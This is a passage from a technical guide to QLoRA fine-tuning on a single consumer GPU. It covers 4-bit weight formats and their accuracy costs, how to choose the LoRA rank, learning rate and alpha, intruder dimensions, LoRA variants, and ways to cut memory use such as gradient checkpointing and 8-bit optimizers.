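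Because the adapter trains alongside the rounded weights, it can also learn to correct some of the rounding error. This may be why QLoRA did so well in its first tests.

### The original tests

Dettmers and colleagues first compared 4-bit formats without any fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The figures are averages over four model families, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary web text:

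| 4-bit format | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|
| Integers | 34.34 |
| Floating point, 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit | 31.07 |
| Floating point, 3 exponent bits | 29.48 |
| NF4 with double quantization | 27.41 |

NF4 clearly wins, but there is no 16-bit figure in this comparison, so it does not show how much accuracy the compression costs.

"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" reports MMLU scores for LLaMA fine-tuned at four sizes on Alpaca and on FLAN v2. The mean score was 53.0 with 16-bit LoRA, 53.1 with NF4 and 52.2 with a 4-bit floating-point format. (The eight NF4 scores in the table average 53.0.) NF4 and 16-bit LoRA differ more in individual settings than in their means. With FLAN v2, NF4 scored 1.3 points lower at 33B and 1.4 points higher at 65B. These differences look like noise between runs because they go in both directions, but with one score per setting, a small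 real loss could easily go undetected.

The comparison with full fine-tuning used smaller models. On a collection of instruction tasks, T5 models with up to 3B parameters scored about the same with QLoRA as with full fine-tuning. With 11B parameters, full fine-tuning scored 62.0, QLoRA 60.9 and 16-bit LoRA 60.7, so the gap probably came from using an adapter rather than from 4-bit storage. The paper states that it did not establish that QLoRA matches full 16-bit fine-tuning at 33B and 65B, because those runs would have cost too much. It bases its claim that the two are equal at those sizes on the comparison with LoRA.

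### Accuracy on newer models

Those tests used the first LLaMA and older models. *QeRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, MIT and two other universities, reports two Qwen2.5 models' scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, before and after training an adapter with reinforcement learning. NVFP4 is a newer 4-bit format from NVIDIA.

| Model and stage | 16-bit | NF4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 61.2 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
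| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 76.1 | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 76.3 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 88.1 | 85.0 | 88.5 |

Compression to NF4 alone lowered scores by 3.7 and 5.8 points. Training recovered all of the loss on the smaller model and about half of it on the larger one. NVIDIA has a stake in NVFP4, but the NF4 results are still useful.

Other comparisons after training mostly found smaller gaps. Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, fine-tuned models of up to 14B on common-sense questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA scored 88.8 and 16-bit LoRA 89.0; on Llama 3.2 3B, they scored 83.25 and 84.0. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports no statistically detectable difference across five benchmarks between NF4 and 16-bit adapters on a 32B model, close to the size people most want to fit on a gaming card. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FALQON*, got a less favourable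 result with the original LLaMA 7B. After training on Alpaca, QLoRA scored 32.7 on MMLU and 16-bit LoRA 34.6, although the two were almost level on common-sense questions.

An average can also hide large changes on particular tests. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ran three models with 7B to 9B parameters on five safety benchmarks, in both NF4 and 16 bits, without fine-tuning them. Most of the 54 paired scores differed by less than 3 points, but five differed by more than 5. The largest gap was 20.7 points, for a Yi model on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

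Storing weights in 4 bits harms some models more than others. Unsloth advises against QLoRA for the whole Qwen3.5 family because compression changes those models more than usual, yet it recommends QLoRA for Qwen3.8-27B. Before training overnight, you could run the unmodified model on a hundred of your own test questions, once in 4 bits and once in 16 bits on a larger rented card. A gap of a few points would not be surprising, and training may close it. If the 4-bit model does far worse, a smaller model in 16 bits may be the better choice.

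### Layers to leave in 16 bits

Some layers can be stored at a precision other than 4 bits. Unsloth varied the precision of one type of layer at a time in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original's. The large expert layers could mostly be reduced to 3 bits. The attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, were much more sensitive to lower precision, as was one small output layer in the part of the model that replaces ordinary attention. Compressing that output layer saved almost no space.

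Storing the wrong part of a model in 4 bits can ruin a training run. Inkling 2 Mini passes the text through some of its layers three times, with small gates that control what carries over between rounds. Unsloth found that with these gates in 4 bits, the loss at the start of training was 3.4 to 3.9, when it should have been 0.4 to 1.2. At that loss, the model gave the correct token a probability of around 3% instead of around 45%. Unsloth's program automatically keeps the gates in 16 bits.

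Which ordinary layers are kept in 16 bits seems to matter much less once the model has been fine-tuned. Islam ranked the layers of several conventional models by how much NF4 distorted them and kept the most distorted fifth in 16 bits. A random selection that used the same amount of memory did about as well, scoring 87.03 against 87.04 on Phi-3-mini. On Qwen2.5-7B, Unsloth's hand-picked list of layers had little overlap with Islam's, but both scored 89.0.

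These findings are compatible because Unsloth measured an untrained 4-bit copy of a model with an unusual design, while Islam measured conventional models after training an adapter that could have corrected the errors. The default settings are probably fine for a conventional model. For a new architecture, it is worth checking that the first few loss values are close to those of the 16-bit model on the same text.

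### Expert layers that stay uncompressed

A program can accept the instruction to load a mixture-of-experts model in 4 bits and still leave most of it in 16. The usual tool for NF4, Dettmers's open-source library bitsandbytes, compresses only the standard building blocks called linear layers. Older versions of Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most training programs use to load models, stored each expert as a set of linear layers. As Unsloth explains, version 5 combines the weights of all the experts in a layer into one large block of numbers to speed up multiplication. Bitsandbytes skips this block because it isn't a linear layer.

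The experts make up nearly all of such a model. In Unsloth's comparison, Inkling 2 Mini took 47.8 GiB after loading in "4-bit" with the standard tools (a GiB is 7% larger than a GB). That is only slightly less than the 49 GiB or so that its 26.4 billion parameters would take at 2 bytes each. With the experts compressed too, the model took 14.5 GiB.

The fix is to compress the experts during loading. Axolotl's *MoE Expert Quantization* describes an option that converts each block of expert weights to 4 bits as it loads and frees the 16-bit original before loading the next. For GLM-4.7-Flash, this cut reserved memory from about 127 GiB to 23 GiB. Users have to turn the option on in the settings file. Comparing the memory in use after loading with the expected half byte per parameter is a useful check for anyone training a mixture-of-experts model.

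Some developers release the experts already in 4 bits. Axolotl's *QLoRA with torchao* cites AMD's version of Kimi K2.6, which stores its weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 but keeps every attention layer at higher precision, consistent with Unsloth's measurements. Axolotl loads such a model as it is.

### What decompression costs in time

QLoRA saves memory but slows training, because the program has to expand every weight at least twice per step. On an RTX 4090, Choi and colleagues measured 5.45 seconds per step for LLaMA 7B with QLoRA and 2.87 seconds with 16-bit LoRA. Islam found a smaller slowdown on an older data-centre card, where 16-bit LoRA ran 17% to 42% faster than QLoRA, depending on the model. Running the compressed model is slower too. In a test of speech-recognition models, *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* (2026) found that NF4 used less memory than 32-bit weights but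 took longer.

A small model is better left in 16 bits if it fits in memory. Islam's 16-bit LoRA run on Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 19.1 GiB, which fits on a 24 GB card. For much larger models, only the 4-bit version fits, and several newer schemes are designed to reduce the slowdown that 4-bit storage causes.

### NVFP4

NVIDIA's answer is to build 4-bit arithmetic into the card. NVFP4 stores each weight as a tiny floating-point number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign. As *QeRL* explains, every block of 16 weights has its own 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix shares one 32-bit scale. The cost is

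4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per weight,

compared with 4.127 for NF4, or 15.2 GB against 13.9 GB for a 27B model. The smaller blocks follow local differences in the size of the weights more closely, which probably explains the smaller losses in the GSM8K table. The values also need no lookup table. *QeRL* blames the unpacking and lookup in NF4 for making text generation 1.5 to 2 times slower during reinforcement learning.

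The format still reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an NVFP4 copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.0% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, down from 85.8% in 16 bits. Its score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell by 1.3 points. That is within the test's margin of error, so someone who ran only MMLU might have missed the loss in mathematics.

Unsloth lists the RTX 50 series among the cards that run its NVFP4 models, but not the RTX 4090. On an older card, the software may expand the model to 16 bits without warning, which loses the memory saving. *What Broke & Why* describes the serving program vLLM doing this while loading a 32B model on an H100, a data-centre card from the previous generation, so that the model again took about 64 GB. This is a limit of vLLM, because *QeRL* trained a 32B model in NVFP4 on a single H100 with its own code.

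For now, fine-tuning on a consumer card usually starts from NF4. Unsloth tells users to train on the bitsandbytes 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, then convert the result to NVFP4 if they want to run it in that format. The conversion may undo part of the training. In *QATFactory* (2026), an 8B Qwen3 model averaged 52.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning in 16 bits, and 48.1% after conversion to NVFP4. Applying the NVFP4 rounding during training gave 50.8% and ran 1.23 times faster. NVFP4 can also speed up ordinary fine-tuning. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned with NVFP4 arithmetic, came close to the 16-bit result on AIME, a mathematics competition.

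### Faster schemes for existing cards

FALQON uses the 8-bit arithmetic that the RTX 4090 already has. Switching LoRA to 8 bits does not help much by itself, because the adapter's matrices are so small that converting them takes more time than the faster multiplication saves. Choi and colleagues therefore merge the adapter into the 8-bit weights from the start. They treat the rounding error in those weights as an already merged adapter and freeze one of its two matrices. Changes to the other matrix collect in a buffer. At each step, the program updates the stored weights using only the rows with the largest changes, since small changes would disappear in rounding.

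With FALQON, LLaMA 7B took 1.80 seconds per step, three times as fast as QLoRA and faster than 16-bit LoRA. The 13B model took 3.26 seconds, against 9.37 with QLoRA. FALQON was more accurate than QLoRA on MMLU after training on Alpaca (34.9 against 32.7), but slightly less accurate after training on OASST1, and it scored 63.2 against 64.4 on common-sense questions. Its main drawback is memory use. At one byte per weight, a 27B model takes 27 GB, so the method suits people who train many adapters for models of up to about 13B.

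AQLoRA makes a smaller change and needs no special arithmetic. It keeps some layers in 16 bits so that they don't need decompression, which made training 4.8% faster than QLoRA with no measurable loss of accuracy. A second setting also places adapters only in the upper part of the model, so the backward pass can stop before the lower layers. This was 11.3% faster than QLoRA but lost 0.1 to 1.5 points of accuracy. The speed gains held in all thirteen timing sessions, but every session used the same type of data-centre card. The 16-bit layers took an extra 0.5 GiB on a 7B model and 1.9 GiB on a 14B one. A 27B model leaves little room for them on a 24 GB card.

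*LowRA* (2025) describes LoRA training on weights stored in less than 2 bits each, down to an average of 1.15. It reports using 30% to 50% less memory with what it calls minimal loss of performance. At 2 bits per weight, a 70B model would take 17.5 GB and could in principle fit on a gaming card, though the rounding might degrade it too much to be useful.

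## Choosing the adapter's size, place and learning rate

Training leaves the 4-bit weights fixed and changes only the adapter. Setting up a run means choosing the adapter's size, the layers it is attached to and its learning rate. A wrong learning rate does the most harm. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found across more than 3,000 experiments that LoRA is far more sensitive to the learning rate than to its other settings.

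### The formula

For each weight matrix W that gets an adapter, LoRA uses a modified matrix:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W turns d_in input numbers into d_out output numbers, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank. The user picks the constant alpha (α), often 16 or 32. The layer formula in the previous section left out the fixed scaling factor α/r, and its L₁ and L₂ were A and B with rows and columns swapped. Training changes only A and B.

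Matrix A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and matrix B turns them into a correction to the output. At rank 16, every correction is therefore a mixture of the same 16 patterns.

Before training, the program fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the model starts by behaving exactly like the original. By the backward-pass formulas in the previous section, each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor. B is zero in the first step, so A's gradient is also zero and only B changes. After that, both can change. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the adapter would never learn.

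For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, the counts are:

W: 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 parameters

B and A: 4096 × 16 + 16 × 4096 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of W

Doubling the rank doubles the number of adapter parameters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports 0.70 billion adapter parameters for Llama 3.1 8B at rank 256, with adapters on all layers. Rank 16 needs a sixteenth of that, about 44 million.

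### Which layers get an adapter

That study, published in September 2025, is the main source for most of these settings. John Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates for each combination. In the supervised runs, they compared loss rather than benchmark scores because loss is less noisy.

A language model's feed-forward layers sit between its attention layers, process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues originally recommended adapters for the attention layers only, and many people followed them. Thinking Machines found that this works clearly worse than putting adapters on the feed-forward layers. Attention adapters at rank 256 performed worse than feed-forward adapters at rank 128, although both had about a quarter of a billion parameters. Adding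 attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not help further. The result held for Llama 3.1 8B and for a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which every expert had its own small adapter.

Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation. Early in fine-tuning, a training step on one example changes the prediction for another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. This product sums over all trained parameters, so the layers with the most parameters contribute most. Adapters on every layer approximate the full sum, while adapters on only the attention layers leave out the largest part.

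In practice, this takes a single setting. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to applying the study in its training library, sets the adapter's target to "all-linear". *QLoRA* had also found that adapters on all layers worked best, so there is little reason to choose anything else.

### How large a rank the data needs

In the Thinking Machines runs, a small adapter learned as fast as a large one at first and then fell behind. The smaller the rank, the sooner this happened. The study estimates an adapter's capacity from two figures. Earlier research on artificial datasets found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. Language-model training text typically has a loss of around 0.69 per token, which is what a probability of one half gives, and this corresponds to 1 bit. For rank 16 on an 8B model:

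44 million parameters × 2 bits = 88 million bits

88 million bits ÷ 1 bit per token = 88 million tokens

This suggests room for tens of millions of tokens. At 300 tokens per answer, the 10,000 Lao translations priced earlier come to only 3 million tokens, and even a rank-1 adapter on an 8B model has about 3 million parameters.

The estimate is rough. The 2 bits are a maximum that networks reach after very long training, and real runs slow down before then. On the other hand, memorising the text would take one bit per token, and learning a style or a format takes much less. The amount a model can learn from each token also varies. Kirkby and O'Neill note that medical notes follow a template, so a small adapter can capture most of what varies, while a set of mathematical proofs of the same length might need a much higher rank. The masked input also contributes some information, because it determines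 which answer is right. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives a more cautious rule of thumb of at least one adapter parameter per answer token, which halves the estimate to 44 million.

Baseten's medical-notes experiment can be used to test the 2-bit rule. With 1,000 examples, Kirkby and O'Neill found no consistent difference between ranks. With 30,000, ranks 1 and 4 had fallen behind, while rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning. Rank 1 began to flatten at around 5,000 examples and rank 4 at around 10,000. A rank-1 adapter on their 4B model has about 2 million parameters, so at 1,000 answer tokens per example the rule predicts flattening at 4,000 examples for rank 1 and 16,000 for rank 4, which is surprisingly close. But elsewhere in the article they put the tokens that count towards the loss at only 200 per example, which would make both predictions five times larger. The rule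 seems accurate enough to distinguish 10,000 examples from a million, but not to make much finer distinctions.

Choosing a rank slightly too low does limited damage. After 25,000 examples, each doubling of the rank lowered the 4B model's final loss by only about 0.009.

Published recommendations for rank still vary widely. Kirkby and O'Neill suggest 8 to 16, Thinking Machines uses 32 by default in its Tinker training service, and Hugging Face lists 256 for supervised fine-tuning. On a consumer card, memory limits the choice. At 12 bytes per trained parameter, an adapter for an 8B model takes about 0.5 GB at rank 16 and 8.4 GB at rank 256. For a few thousand examples, rank 16 is a sensible start, and rank 256 would mostly waste memory.

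### The learning rate

Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. The group tried a range of rates for both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a formula to the results. The best multiplier was 9.8, regardless of the model's size. If full fine-tuning works well at 0.00002, a good starting rate for LoRA is about 0.0002.

According to Thinking Machines, people who switch from full fine-tuning often keep their old learning rate and conclude that LoRA works badly. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) give an example of how much a low rate can hurt results. They trained Gemma-3-1B with LoRA on mathematics problems in batches of 16, and the model scored 20.0% at a rate of 0.0002 but 11.2% at 0.00002. Raising the rate to 0.002 hurt even more, reducing the score to 1.5%.

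Very short runs need an even higher rate, about 15 times that of full fine-tuning. While B is close to zero, changes to A have almost no effect, so the adapter learns slowly at first and speeds up as B grows. A short run spends much of its time in the slow phase. Thinking Machines counts runs of up to around 100 steps as very short, and calls the evidence preliminary. One pass through 1,000 examples in batches of 16 takes 63 steps, so many home projects are in this range.

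Nobody has fully explained the factor of ten. The obvious derivation treats full fine-tuning as LoRA at the highest possible rank. It predicts a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and an α of 32.

### Why the best rate hardly depends on the rank

The product BA is a sum of r terms, one for each column b of B and the matching row a of A:

BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ

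All the terms start from the same random distribution, so the first training step changes each of them by the same amount on average. Their sum therefore grows in proportion to r, and dividing by r keeps the expected size of the change the same at every rank. Thinking Machines saw learning curves so similar at different ranks that it suspected a bug. Over a whole run, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

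Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, extend the argument beyond the first step, using a simplified version of Adam. Let η be the learning rate, n the model's width and m the factor in front of BA, which is α/r in the usual formula. At the best rate, the change in a layer's output per step is proportional to η² · m · r · n. To keep this the same size at every rank, the learning rate must follow

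η ∝ 1 / √(m · r · n)

With a fixed alpha, m is proportional to 1/r, so the rank cancels out and the best learning rate doesn't depend on it. If m is constant, the best learning rate falls with the square root of the rank, so an adapter with four times the rank needs half the learning rate. Chen and colleagues' tests on language and image models broadly agree with both predictions.

Many recipes set alpha to twice the rank, which keeps the factor α/r at 2, so it no longer offsets the effect of changing the rank. Going from rank 16 to rank 64 then calls for about half the learning rate, whereas with alpha fixed at 32 the learning rate can stay the same.

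### Whether to raise alpha instead

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), from the Chinese company JD and several universities, confirms the tenfold rate at an alpha of 16 but treats it as a symptom of too small an alpha. As alpha rose in its experiments, the best learning rate fell and the lowest achievable loss improved. The argument starts from what one step does to the product BA, where ΔA and ΔB are the changes to the two matrices:

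change in BA = B · ΔA + ΔB · A + ΔB · ΔA

The first two terms move the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. The third is a by-product that may move them in any direction. Adam makes ΔA and ΔB proportional to the learning rate, so raising the rate tenfold makes the first two terms ten times larger and the third a hundred times larger. Raising alpha scales all three equally.

The paper therefore recommends using the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, with an alpha of 256 · √r, or 1,024 at rank 16. On Llama 2 7B at rank 128, LoRA averaged 42.7 over five mathematics, coding and common-sense scores with the best learning rate and 44.9 with the best alpha, compared with 44.6 for full fine-tuning.

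Thinking Machines, by contrast, could not improve on an alpha of 32, and shows that with Adam, changing alpha has partly the same effect as changing the learning rate. It seems best to tune the learning rate first and try a very large alpha only later, with a much lower learning rate. At the usual LoRA rate, an alpha of 1,024 would probably ruin the run.

### Batch size

The batch size is the number of examples that contribute to each update. Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning when training on 10,000 reasoning examples. The gap was small at a batch size of 32 and shrank during training, but it persisted at larger sizes, even with a higher rank. The likely cause is that a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, and Hugging Face advises staying below 32, which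 suits the limited memory of a consumer card.

A change in batch size does require a new learning rate. In the Gemma-3-1B experiment, Lee and colleagues found these best settings for plain LoRA:

| Batch size | Best learning rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0002 | 20.0% |
| 64 | 0.00063 | 20.5% |
| 128 | 0.0011 | 20.3% |

The scores differ by no more than the variation between runs, so a user with limited time can fix the batch size at 16 and test only learning rates.

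### A third less arithmetic

LoRA also reduces the computation in each training step. Take a square weight matrix with N rows and N columns and count the multiplications for one token. Full fine-tuning needs

N² (output) + N² (gradient for the previous layer) + N² (gradient for W) = 3N²

LoRA never computes the third item. It needs the gradients for A and B instead, and each of these matrices has only N · r entries. A forward and backward pass costs 3Nr for each, so the total is

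2N² + 6Nr

Dividing this by 3N² gives ⅔ + 2r/N, the share of full fine-tuning's arithmetic that LoRA does. For N = 4096, that is 67% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. The count leaves out the attention calculation, which matters for long texts. It also assumes that the program multiplies the input by A and then by B, which takes 131,072 multiplications at rank 16, rather than by the product BA, which would take 16.8 million.

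He and colleagues instead state that LoRA adds computation in training. It does add some in the forward pass, but in theory it saves more by not computing gradients for the frozen weights. The saving may be smaller in practice because graphics cards handle many small multiplications inefficiently. With QLoRA, the time spent expanding the 4-bit weights can easily cancel out the rest of the saving.

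### Is LoRA as good as full fine-tuning?

For supervised training, Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as much per example as full fine-tuning and reaches the same loss, under two conditions. The adapters must cover all layers, and the dataset must fit within their capacity. Baseten's results at rank 8 and above agree. (In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough.)

LoRA still trails full fine-tuning on very large datasets, though few people would attempt such a run on one gaming card. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 long reasoning traces. Full fine-tuning averaged 44.1 on five mathematics, science and coding tests. LoRA at rank 256 averaged 40.9 with ten times the learning rate and 42.8 with a large alpha. The adapter's limited capacity could explain the gap. If the traces averaged 4,000 tokens, they would total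 1.4 billion tokens, about as many as the 2-bit rule allows for rank 256 on a model of this size.

Thinking Machines reports no runs on a 4-bit base model, so none of this directly tests QLoRA. The tenfold rule probably applies to QLoRA as well, since it does its arithmetic in 16 bits and 0.0002 is a typical learning rate for it too. It is still wise to try two or three rates on a small part of the data before a long run.

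### Intruder dimensions

Equal scores do not prove that the two methods produce the same model. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call the equivalence an illusion. They compared the weights with a standard tool called singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into parts, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. Shuttleworth and colleagues took the ten strongest parts of each fine-tuned matrix and compared their directions with all those of the original matrix. They call a direction an intruder dimension if it doesn't closely resemble any of the original ones. LLaMA 2 7B had many intruder dimensions after LoRA training at ranks up to 256, but almost none after full fine-tuning.

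The intruders appear to make the model forget old skills. In a LLaMA 2 model trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled the strongest intruder in each matrix down to 30% of its strength. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. When they scaled down an original direction of similar strength instead, forgetting increased.

In the same paper, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both did equally well on the new task, and it forgot more only at high learning rates. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small model on six tasks in a row and merged the adapter into the weights after each, intruder dimensions accumulated and the model lost earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Keeping a separate adapter for each task is safer for anyone who plans to keep training the same model.

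Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when intruders appear. Each weight matrix has a threshold, which they calculate from the original weights alone. An intruder emerges roughly when

(α/r) · (strength of the strongest direction in BA) > threshold

The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the scanned layers, and worked equally well on six adapters made by other people, two of them with QLoRA. It also explains why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over hundreds of directions, the strongest of which was 100 to 200 times too weak to reach it, while LoRA has to concentrate its changes in at most r directions.

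Models differ enormously in how close they come to the threshold. With the same recipe at rank 256, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in 91% of the layers of Mistral 7B, in 8% to 17% for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in none for OLMo 2 7B. They then retrained Mistral at half the learning rate:

| Mistral 7B | Before training | Rate 0.0002 | Rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with intruders | – | 91% | 27% |
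| School mathematics (the new task) | – | 64.6% | 68.8% |
| Common-sense test (an old skill) | 62.6% | 53.4% | 59.0% |

Halving the learning rate recovered most of the lost skill without weakening the new one. It made no difference for Qwen, which had lost almost nothing.

LoRA does change the weights differently, but the damage to old skills depends mostly on how hard the user trains. If two learning rates teach the task equally well, the lower one is the better choice. Raising alpha carries the same risk because it also pushes an adapter towards the threshold. The experiments in favour of a large alpha mainly measured how well models learned new tasks, so its effect on old skills is less clear.

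### Improved versions of LoRA

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA, and training programs offer several of them as options. The best known are:

| Variant | What it changes |
|---|---|
| rsLoRA | Divides alpha by √r instead of r |
| LoRA+ | Gives B a higher learning rate than A |
| DoRA | Trains the size and the direction of the weights separately |
| PiSSA | Starts A and B from the strongest directions of W |
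| LoFT | Adjusts Adam's running averages to imitate full fine-tuning |

The papers that introduced LoRA variants often reported large gains. *LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026), for example, claims that its method consistently outperforms standard LoRA-style methods. But Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants used a single fixed learning rate. A variant can score higher in such a comparison just because that rate suits it.

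Lee and colleagues therefore tuned the learning rate separately for plain LoRA and nine variants, including DoRA, PiSSA and LoFT. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods finished within 0.84 points of each other. PiSSA needed about a tenth of plain LoRA's learning rate, because the loss curves about ten times more sharply at its starting point. In further tests of PiSSA, DoRA and two other variants on models of up to 13B, the gaps at rank 128 stayed below 2 points. Across other ranks on Gemma-3-1B, the largest gap was 2.15 points. LoFT was not in those larger tests, so there is less evidence on it.

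Neither rsLoRA nor LoRA+ was among the nine, but *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* has figures for both. On Llama 2 7B at rank 128 and a fixed learning rate of 0.00002, plain LoRA averaged 33.5, LoRA+ 34.7, rsLoRA 37.4 and PiSSA 37.7. Plain LoRA with a tuned rate reached 42.7. The variants might also have improved with tuning, but the result shows how much of a method's apparent advantage could come from a better learning rate. At any single rank, rsLoRA is plain LoRA with a larger alpha. He and colleagues tested 20 variants and concluded that well-tuned LoRA matches or beats most of them.

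A beginner can therefore leave these options off and do two or three trial runs at different learning rates instead. The small differences that remain depend on the rank. On Gemma-3-1B, Lee and colleagues found DoRA about one point ahead of plain LoRA at rank 8, while PiSSA trailed at ranks up to 32 and caught up only at higher ranks.

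## Fitting the run into one card's memory and paying for it

Training stops with an out-of-memory error if it needs more VRAM than the card has, even for a fraction of a second. The peak is therefore what counts, and the weights are only part of it. A QLoRA run keeps six things on the card:

| On the card | What sets its size |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Number of parameters |
| Layers left in 16 bits, mainly the input embedding and the output layer | Vocabulary × width |
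| Adapter, its gradients and Adam's averages | Rank |
| Activations | Text length × batch size × width × layers |
| Output scores | Text length × batch size × vocabulary |
| Weights briefly expanded to 16 bits | Largest matrix, or group of experts |

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent one token internally. The input embedding is a table that holds the starting numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The output layer turns the final numbers into a score for every possible next token.

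*QLoRA* reports memory use for LLaMA 7B, trained on one example at a time. The base model took 5,048 MB, including the layers that stay in 16 bits. The adapter, with 0.2% as many parameters as the model, took 26 MB. Gradients and averages at 12 bytes per trained parameter would bring that to about 160 MB. A smaller adapter would save almost no memory, and Dettmers and colleagues concluded that they could put adapters on every layer without using much more. The input gradients, which the backward pass sends from layer to layer, took 567 MB, more than twenty times as much as the adapter's weights.

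### Gradient checkpointing

Normally, the program keeps all the activations until the backward pass needs them. With gradient checkpointing, it keeps only the input to each layer and discards the activations computed inside the layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the program runs that layer forward again from the saved input, computes the gradients and discards the recomputed activations. It therefore holds a full set of activations for only one layer at a time.

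In the LLaMA 7B measurement, checkpointing cut the 567 MB to an average of 18 MB per text. The ratio is about 32, the number of layers in that model.

Checkpointing adds a second forward pass. By the count in the previous section, LoRA needs about 2N² multiplications per token for an N × N matrix, and checkpointing adds another N², which increases the arithmetic by half. For full fine-tuning, the increase is from 3N² to 4N², or a third. Spheron's *GPU VRAM Requirements to Fine-Tune LLMs in 2026* (2026), from a company that rents out GPUs, puts the extra compute time at 25% to 30%, which is closer to the full fine-tuning case. With QLoRA, checkpointing also means expanding each 4-bit weight three times per step instead of twice. It is still worth turning on first, because without it a large model's activations can take more space than its 4-bit weights.

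### Output scores and expanded weights

The output scores are easy to overlook because they exist only for a moment at the end of the forward pass. For a text of 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 250,000, stored in 32 bits, they take

2,048 × 250,000 × 4 bytes = 2.05 GB

and their gradient takes the same again. A program can avoid most of this by computing the loss for a few hundred positions at a time, or by combining the steps so that it never stores the full table. Unsloth reports that doing so for Inkling 2 Mini removed 2.29 GB from one of the two cards in its test.

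The expanded weights take little memory in an ordinary model, because only one matrix is expanded at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, they take much more if the program expands all of a layer's experts together. Inkling 2 Mini has 128 experts per layer, and Unsloth reduced the memory for expanding them from 1.27 GB to 0.18 GB per card by limiting how much it expands at once.

### Optimizers, batches and text length

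An 8-bit optimizer stores each of Adam's two averages in 8 bits instead of 32, with a shared scale for each block of values, much as NF4 does for weights. This reduces the memory needed per trained parameter from 12 bytes to 6. The saving would be 162 GB for full fine-tuning of a 27B model, but it is only 0.6 GB for an adapter with 100 million parameters. An 8-bit optimizer hardly slows training, so there is little reason not to use one.

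A paged optimizer can keep a run from crashing when a long text causes a spike in memory use. It uses a feature of NVIDIA's software that moves blocks of data, called pages, between the card and the computer's main memory, much as an operating system moves data to disk when memory runs short. During a spike, Adam's averages move to main memory, and they return when the optimizer needs them. Dettmers and colleagues call this critical for training the 33B model on 24 GB and the 65B model on 48 GB. In their test on the 65B model with batches of 16, a paged optimizer was as fast as a regular one, but they did not measure how much frequent paging slows a run.

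Paging the optimizer state can't free more memory than that state occupies. Spheron claims paging saves 2 to 6 GB and recommends it mainly for QLoRA on 7B to 32B models, but its own table lists only 0.6 to 2 GB of optimizer state for such runs.

Reducing the batch size saves more memory. In gradient accumulation, the program processes, say, four examples one after another, adds up their gradients and updates the adapter once, so the card holds the activations of only one example at a time. The update is the same as for a batch of four, as long as the program divides the sum by the total number of answer tokens in all four examples. If it averaged each example separately, tokens in short replies would count for more than tokens in long ones. Accumulation is somewhat slower, because a GPU works less efficiently on a single short text and QLoRA has to expand the weights for every example instead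 of once per batch. Unsloth's recipes for both Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini process one example at a time and accumulate four.

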